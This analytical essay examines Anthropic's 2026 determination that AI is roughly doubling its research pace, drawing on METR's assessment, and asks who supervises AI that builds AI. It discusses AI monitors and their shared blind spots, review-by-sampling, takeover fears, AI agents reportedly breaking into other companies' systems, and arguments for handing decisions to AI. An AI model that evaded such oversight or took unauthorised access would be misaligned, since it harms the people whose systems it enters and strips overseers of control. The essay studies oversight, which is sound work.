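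The company's sincerity is the hardest thing to test with documents. At the opening bell on 19 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because he can now say such things without giving much up. In September he called for slower AI development, and his company released a new version of its Opus model a week later. Holding back a finished, profitable model while a competitor sold a similar one would be much better evidence.

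## Shelly Palmer's question: who supervises AI that builds AI?

Shelly Palmer asked who would be in charge when Anthropic reached a threshold, while most reporters asked how close it was. Palmer, a professor at Syracuse University and the head of an AI consultancy, posted about the filing on 4 November 2026, two days after the amendment. He says he made the post with AI assistance, so readers have to trust that he checked what the AI produced, which is a mild version of the problem he describes.

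Palmer accurately reports Anthropic's statement that it does not expect to be able to let Claude design successive models safely without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". He then treats Claude's current help in building its successors as recursive self-improvement (RSI). He asks for a better definition of "meaningful" supervision and ends by predicting AI too capable for people to understand.

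People still take part when Claude helps develop its successor, so this is not full recursive self-improvement (RSI). The two are easy to confuse because both involve a feedback loop. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's filing as saying that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thought in May that full RSI was still to come. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

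If anything, correcting the mistake makes Palmer's question more urgent, because the quality of human supervision matters most while humans still supervise the work.

### Approving a change without understanding it

Palmer's strongest point is that a person can approve a decision they barely understand. Suppose an engineer signs off 400 changes a day that Claude has made to Anthropic's training software. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she would have 72 seconds for each, but the company's records would still show a human approval for every change. If a proper review takes ten minutes, she could do only 48 a day, or 12%, and the company would need nine engineers to review everything.

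This engineer has the authority to stop the work, since a change she rejects goes no further. She may also be able to understand any one of the changes if she studies it. But she lacks the time, which Anthropic could fix by hiring more people.

Now suppose Claude submits only one change a day, a new training method whose effects she can't predict. She has all day to examine it and full authority to reject it, but she doesn't understand it, and eight more engineers with the same training wouldn't help. An outside expert might understand it and have a week to study it, but lack the authority to reject it. All three cases could be called "human supervision", and the word "meaningful" doesn't make clear which of them Anthropic would rule out.

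The engineer could examine a random sample and approve the rest without reading them. If one of the 400 changes is harmful, she has a 12% chance of looking at it. If ten are harmful, she has about a 72% chance of looking at one or more. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that Claude has a bad habit, but it would probably miss a single dangerous change. She would do better to start with the riskiest changes, but at that speed another AI system would probably have to rank all 400.

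The European Union's AI Act (2024) partly defines supervision. It requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. This covers authority and understanding fairly well, but the Act sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. The rule applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not to a laboratory's own research.

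A developer could measure supervision by slipping faulty changes into the review queue and publishing the share that reviewers catch, along with the time they spend on each change. It could also ask reviewers to predict what a change will do before anyone runs it. Catching 19 of 20 planted faults would be good evidence of real supervision, while catching two would suggest that reviewers were approving changes without checking them. The test is limited because people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

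### IQ scores and the last machine

Palmer expresses his prediction about incomprehensible AI partly in IQ points, with 160 for a brilliant person and 1,600 for a machine. The second number has no meaning, because an IQ score ranks a person against a population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 160 is four standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 30,000 reaches it. A score of 1,600 would be a hundred standard deviations above the average, and no population is large enough to rank anyone there. It also would not mean ten times as clever as 160, since the scale has no true zero.

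The prediction depends only on the claim that reviewers will stop being able to follow the work, not on the number. That could happen in one field long before it happens in others. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a broader version of the same fear, that within five to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

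Sometimes people can check a result without understanding how anyone found it. A program can verify a mathematical proof line by line even if no mathematician can grasp the whole argument at once. But no equivalent program exists for checking a new way of training AI. A model can pass every available test and then behave badly in a situation that nobody tested, so Palmer's worry applies more to AI research than to mathematics.

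His idea of a "last machine" goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition, which people often omit when they repeat the argument, raises Palmer's question of who supervises AI that builds AI.

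Good's argument depends on better designers continuing to find improvements as the easy ones run out. Suppose a machine that scores 100 designs one that scores 120. If each later gain is half the previous one, the next scores are 130, 135 and 137.5, and they never pass 140. If each machine is instead 20% better than its designer, the tenth successor scores about 619. Both series begin with the step from 100 to 120, so people can't tell from that first improvement which one they are in.

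The history of computer chips gives some reason to doubt that an explosion would happen. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The doublings still continued for decades because the industry kept adding researchers. An AI developer can add them much faster by running more copies of a model, until it runs out of chips. So diminishing returns might slow an explosion without preventing it. Supervision could also fail without an explosion, if a score of 140 is already more than the reviewers can follow.

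### Anthropic's staff and board

Anthropic's researchers are the obvious supervisors. They know the systems best, and the policy changes the company was considering in its filing would have them approve certain research decisions. Amodei defended this principle on 25 November, arguing, as Castro reports, that if AI builds successive frontier models too autonomously, the models' capabilities could advance faster than people can control them or adapt. The Straits Times pointed out that he did not say how much autonomy would be too much.

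The people who know the systems best may still not know them well enough. Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, according to Fortune (2026). Staff also have reasons to let training runs go ahead. Their employer loses money when a model is late, and a researcher who blocks a run may expect a competitor to do the same run a month later. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who thought they couldn't safely slow the race on their own. They had the authority to stop their own work but saw little point in doing so alone.

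The board can overrule the staff. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October, explains that an independent trust elects a majority of the directors, and that the founders have 50.1% of the vote on the remaining seats and on shareholder proposals generally. This makes it hard for investors to force Anthropic to go faster or to slow down.

In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan does come from an industry that has to show its products are safe before selling them. The two directors have plenty of authority, but they have other careers and almost no time for this work, and they can't read training code. Most of their understanding will have to come from summaries written by the Anthropic staff they supervise, possibly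 with Claude's help.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

A second AI system could read all 400 of the engineer's changes and pass her the suspicious ones. Suppose it catches nine harmful changes out of ten and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. She would get about eight false alarms a day, which she could examine properly in 80 minutes. Anthropic's safety policy already provides for something like this, in which AI searches the logs of AI development once the company meets the AI research threshold.

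That would mostly solve her time problem. It would not help her understand a flagged change that is beyond her, and she would never see the one harmful change in ten that the monitor misses. Adding another monitor helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful changes independently would together miss 1%, but they would still miss 10% if they had the same blind spots. Models from one developer, trained on similar data, probably share quite a few.

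The monitor needs supervision too. People can test it with planted faults, as they can test human reviewers, but a monitor that catches faults people understand may still miss ones they don't. AI monitors can greatly extend human supervision, but someone still has to be able to tell whether the monitors work.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Since October, outside evaluators have also worked on Anthropic's premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says this includes company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that the company could not silence the evaluators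 because it has no veto over what they publish. It can, however, require some redactions.

When Amodei proposed the idea in September, he compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before the access began. He argued that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there.

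The last of these objections is the strongest. METR's staff are in the building by invitation and can't stop a training run, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator, and the regulator can order it to stop what it is doing.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks rules like those for accountants would force METR to withdraw. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator can meet these criteria and still be good friends with the people whose work they assess. The counterargument is that such ties are hard to avoid, because few people know enough to do the job and most of them have worked or socialised with one another,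 though the ties can still be harmful.

METR's power comes mainly from publishing its findings. Because Anthropic is now a listed company, a METR report that contradicted what Anthropic had told investors could move the share price and help anyone suing the company. But Anthropic's redactions weaken this power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping it from other AI developers. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions and describe what was missing, but the public did not get most of the reasons for those conclusions.

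According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders need access to the evidence to repeat a test on it.

Six people also can't examine thousands of changes. They would do better to check the supervisors, for example by planting the faults and publishing how many Anthropic's reviewers caught. It's hard to see how publishing that number could help a competitor build a better model.

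### The auditors due by 31 December

The remaining answer is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments that six companies, including Anthropic, signed on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the administration. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

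Stan notes that the auditors, once hired, have no deadline for finishing. The accord also has no law behind it that decides which auditors count as independent, and no regulator that inspects their work. Companies hire and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors are subject to both.

The White House's description of the controls also does not address Palmer's question. Their purpose, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers. But a model could stay within its permissions and still design a successor that nobody understands, and an auditor who checked only for unexpected access would find nothing wrong.

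Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, so it may think it has already done part of what it promised. If so, the new auditor would add most if it had what METR lacks, such as a larger staff or a contract that Anthropic can't easily end.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

All of these arrangements assume that people should stay in charge. But in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said many people inside Anthropic believe humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars, which people should let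 drive once the statistics show that they are safer.

Executives at other AI companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

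Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and added, "People don't always think it's good." He was distinguishing people who expect a handover from people who want one. Mills should have made the same distinction in her evidence about Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which is plainly a preference. But she also lists his 2024 remark that AI systems will lead research teams and give orders to people, which, as she quotes it, is a prediction. IT Home made a similar mistake when it presented Anthropic's forecast about safety as an intention. Mills does report that Amodei sees "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

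Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will", a phrase from the Axios headline. The article's opening claim was about some decision-making power, and his answer to that was more complicated. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thought more autonomy was "clearly desirable in many cases" and accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

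He had a point about his rivals, since Castro notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so their stated positions are close. But Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many Anthropic employees hold the view Mills described.

Designing the next Claude is hard to classify as either governing or doing a task. It looks like a large software job, but the designer also shapes how the new model will behave in every later job. Amodei seems to recognise this, since he named it as an area where limits may be necessary.

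The comparison with cars is also weakest here. If self-driving cars made a million trips without a fatal crash, statisticians could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about three in a million. If Claude designed ten successors alone without a disaster, the same calculation would only show that the risk was below about 26% for each new model. To get evidence as good as the cars', Anthropic would have to let Claude build an enormous number of models unsupervised before anyone knew whether that was safe.

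## 5 November to December 2026: the METR reviews and the second amendment

METR published two reviews on 5 November, three days after the first amendment. One assesses how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The other covers the section on automated research in the company's August risk report. On 10 November Anthropic filed the second amendment, in which it wrote that it had met the AI research threshold. Eight days earlier it had written that it might soon do so.

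### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

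Some of the scores came from unreleased Anthropic models. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try those models, so it couldn't rerun tests to check the scores. METR did learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. That date matters because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

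The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI devised to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
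| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The range in the second row is so wide because nobody can directly observe how much harder one test is than another. Suppose last year's model got half the questions right on a moderately hard test, and this year's gets half right on a very hard one. The model has gained 10 points if the very hard test sits 10 points above the other on the scale, and 20 if it sits 20 points above. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so nobody can tell from the data which is right. The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

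METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the change.

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed with it. It rests partly on evidence other than the index, and Anthropic redacted much of that evidence.

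Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then returned to its old speed. That argument is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

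He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes the finding a little more credible, because the team was less likely to read one into the data.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace had risen from 10 points a year to 19, AI would be responsible for roughly 7 of the extra 9 points. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, was not the explanation.

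Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, which is a reason not to treat 80% as a measurement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life", or early hints that such contributions might come soon. The assessment therefore supports the claim that AI helps people do research, but not headlines about Claude building itself.

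In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra tried to work out how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms. In the RSP's example, double the normal pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, as in a normal year, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year, so that is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Her own range is two to three years.

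The next step is to work out how much labour faster algorithmic progress takes. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery with the same chips takes 3² = 9 times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra arrives at a roughly tenfold increase in labour.

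In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own tenfold figure. The polls support her figure less than the match suggests, because METR treated them as very loose evidence and her figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If labour counts for a third of the result instead of half, a threefold gain needs 27 times the labour, and if it counts for two-thirds, about five times. Her argument that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling research labour holds under any of these weights.

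On 6 November, she concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic announced the same thing four days later.

### The August risk report and the factor of 1.97

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company didn't believe its work was moving twice as fast, and SiliconANGLE added that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

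METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but then wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

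METR has the stronger argument, though Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a statement of its best guess. The company's estimate was below two, and it suspected that the true figure was lower still. But "less than two" could mean 1.1 or 1.97, and a reader who pictured 1.3 would have thought the threshold was far away. Outsiders most needed the sentence saying that the figure could plausibly exceed two, but it was in the version they couldn't read.

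METR and Anthropic disagreed much less about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that they had by 15 July, the date the risk report applied to, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

METR (2026) had taken a similar position in May, when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked what had become the main question by the autumn, whether AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

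### Why 1.97 and 2.03 should not give different answers

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%. No measurement of AI progress is anywhere near that precise.

Suppose the estimate is 1.97 with a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of 0.3, which would be fairly good for this field. With no other information, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. With an estimate of 2.03, the chance is about 54%. The answer to "has the company met the threshold?" changes from no to yes, though the evidence is almost the same. To tell the two figures apart reliably, Anthropic would need a standard error of about 0.015, which is 20 times smaller and would take roughly 400 times as much independent data.

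The baseline causes the same problem. If models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19.7, the ratio is 1.97. If a review of the old scores lowers the earlier gain to 9.8 points, the ratio becomes 2.01, and the company has met the threshold without any change in its research.

METR didn't apply the RSP's test exactly, either. It compared the new pace with the average of an earlier period rather than with the policy's two baselines. If either baseline was 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise to 19 would be an increase by a factor of about 1.6.

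The threshold is still useful, because a company has to start taking precautions at some point, and any point will be somewhat arbitrary. But too much depends on a single threshold. If Anthropic's models crossed it on 15 July rather than 10 November, the measures that the policy attaches to it came nearly four months late. In the RSP, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding measures. A company at 1.97 would then already be doing most of what it would have to do at 2.03, and the argument over the last 1.5% would matter much less.

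### The second amendment

Anthropic wrote on 10 November that it had "made a determination" that it had met the threshold. It based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on results from current models.

The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough, so "have met" does not necessarily mean that the doubling has happened. Anthropic had made the decision it reported, but that decision rested partly on a forecast that could turn out to be wrong. If the next few models disappoint, Anthropic will have met the threshold in November without the acceleration ever reaching a factor of two.

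The forecast was only one basis. The filing also mentions the overall rate of progress, and Anthropic told investors that its AI systems had "already been accelerating" its research. The company kept its admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration.

Anthropic removed the sentence stating that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Zinner gives good reason to doubt the obvious inference that Anthropic had now designated one, because a document the company published a day earlier suggests it had not. The company may have found the old sentence confusing next to the new one, or it may have had an unreleased model in mind, and the filing doesn't settle the matter.

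Anthropic also did not explain what had changed since 2 November. METR's reviews came out in between, but Anthropic can't have learned much from their publication, since it had already gone through them for redactions. The reviews were new to everyone else, however. Once an outside evaluator had published an estimate of about two, a prospectus that still treated the threshold as a future possibility would have looked out of date, and prospective buyers were about to rely on it. That is a plausible reason for the timing, though there is no direct evidence for it.

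### Claude Mythos 5.2

The document from the day before was the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic wrote in this one that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

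Anthropic said on 9 November that its newest released model had not met the threshold, and on 10 November that the company itself had met it. Zinner reconciles the two statements by noting that the card covers one model, while the filing covers where the company expects its research to go.

As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 20 points a year, progress up to and including Mythos 5.2 has run at 19, and Anthropic expects the next two models to bring it to 22. The evidence from Mythos 5.2 would then not meet the threshold, even though Anthropic expects double the old pace.

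The distinction is valid, but it matters less than it first appears to. A model can't speed up the research that produced it. If AI does make the next two models arrive twice as fast, the AI responsible will be whatever Anthropic's researchers were using in the meantime, which could be Mythos 5.2 or an internal model the public has never seen. Readers reassured by the system card are therefore looking at the model that shows the acceleration last, rather than at the models causing it.

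### What stayed private

The determination depends on forecasts, and Anthropic redacted forecasts from METR's assessment. METR listed the material it had seen but could not describe, which included forecasts for future models, estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's conclusion that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most alarming statement in the assessment, and the public has to take it almost entirely on trust. Cotra says Anthropic redacted the reasons behind the 80%, so the public has to take those on trust too. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

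Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is serious if AI research is accelerating dangerously, because publishing ways to speed it up would make things worse. It is also convenient for a company with competitors, and it doesn't obviously cover everything on METR's list. A competitor could do a lot with a description of a new training method, but it is harder to see how it could use a bare forecast that the next model will score 12 points higher.

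Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any assessment at all, but backed a proposal that Congress should subpoena the full version. A subpoena would let people with the authority to act on the evidence see it, without necessarily showing it to other developers.

Another gap arose because Anthropic dropped one of the planned checks halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. In the November warning, the company told investors that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. The dropped check would have provided some of the most direct evidence about that risk.

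METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The press after 5 November

The Associated Press had left the November warning out of its report on the first amendment, but it gave METR's finding its own headline. In the version on the website of KGTV, a San Diego television station, the summary begins with the statement that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" (AP, 2026).

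This one-line summary is fair but loses some detail. "Developing its AI systems" could mean releasing them twice as often, whereas METR measured how fast scores on well-specified tasks were improving. "A year ago" refers to a 19-month period that ended a year ago. The summary makes clear that the estimate came from outside the company, but it omits that 1.3 would have been an unsurprising answer.

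The Tallahassee station WTXL also ran AP's story, with the same headline and the same publication time to the second. Both stations got it through the broadcasting group Scripps. The only sign of doubt in the Scripps headline was the added word "reportedly", which suggested that the finding might not be true, when the real uncertainty was about its size. The two stations' identical texts count as one report, as do the identical flashes on X on 2 November.

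The next morning EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) was more exact. Its headline specifies benchmark progress, gives the measured figure and dates the comparison. The line below it adds that AI probably drove much of the gain, that METR cited no decisive evidence for this, and that the broader estimate was substantially uncertain. Readers unfamiliar with the index may have found it dry, but they would have understood the finding roughly correctly.

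Specialists reacted more strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described on 18 November how forecasters were bringing forward their dates for very powerful AI in response to METR. Cotra had called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Others were sceptical. The forecasters' revisions were large for a response to a report whose best evidence outsiders could not see, although METR's access to that evidence is also the reason to take its conclusions seriously.

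The second amendment seems to have attracted far less attention. A search for reports that Anthropic "had met" the threshold found only Zinner's newsletter, which had quoted "may imminently meet" the weekend before and is the only publication known to have reported both statements. This was a single search, and some of the larger outlets may well have followed up, but any such reports were harder to find than those of the forecast a week earlier.

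The decision should have received more coverage than the warning, since a company deciding that it has met a safety threshold is bigger news than the company saying it soon might. Some of the reasons it didn't are probably mundane. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so reporters would have had to compare versions of a long filing for the second time in eight days. The roadshow began the same day, which gave financial reporters a more pressing subject. After headlines that Anthropic was "very close" to AI that builds itself, a formal decision about a rate of progress may also have sounded like old news, or even a retreat.

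### Google DeepMind's steady index

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had reported in October that it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

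That last case would not count towards the threshold under Anthropic's policy, however high the score, because automated research was not the cause. The report also confirms that AI can write most of a laboratory's code without doubling its progress.

The two companies may differ because AI actually helps more at Anthropic, because they use different indexes, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was slower and therefore easier to double. An evaluator with access to both companies' internal models could find out by applying one method to both. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together is a step toward such a comparison, but it can't replace internal data from Google DeepMind.

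The contrast also became less clear within weeks. On 29 November The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps to build its successors. AI could be a major factor even if the rate of progress is steady, if it is making up for ideas getting harder to find. The laboratory may also have sped up since it gathered the data for October. Either way, an executive's explanation for faster product releases is weaker evidence than an index.

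### The record up to early December

Anthropic promised more information in both of its November documents. In the filing, it wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. In the system card, it said it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration. None of the commentary on the second amendment mentions such a report.

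METR published again on 20 November, presenting its tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR also reported that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult, which is a problem for a threshold that depends on measurement. If tests become less informative as models improve, the margin of error around any future figure like 1.97 will grow.

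The share sale went ahead, and trading began nine days after the second amendment. Anyone who read the amended prospectus before buying could have learned that Anthropic considered itself past the threshold. The shares rose 17% on the first day, but investors were also weighing the company's revenue, losses and computing bill, so the rise does not show how many had read the amended prospectus or what they thought of it.

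The scaling policy seems to have changed less than the filing did. No version newer than 3.4 appears in the commentary on the second amendment. By the time Anthropic decided it had passed the threshold, it hadn't announced any of the human-approval rules it was considering on 2 November.
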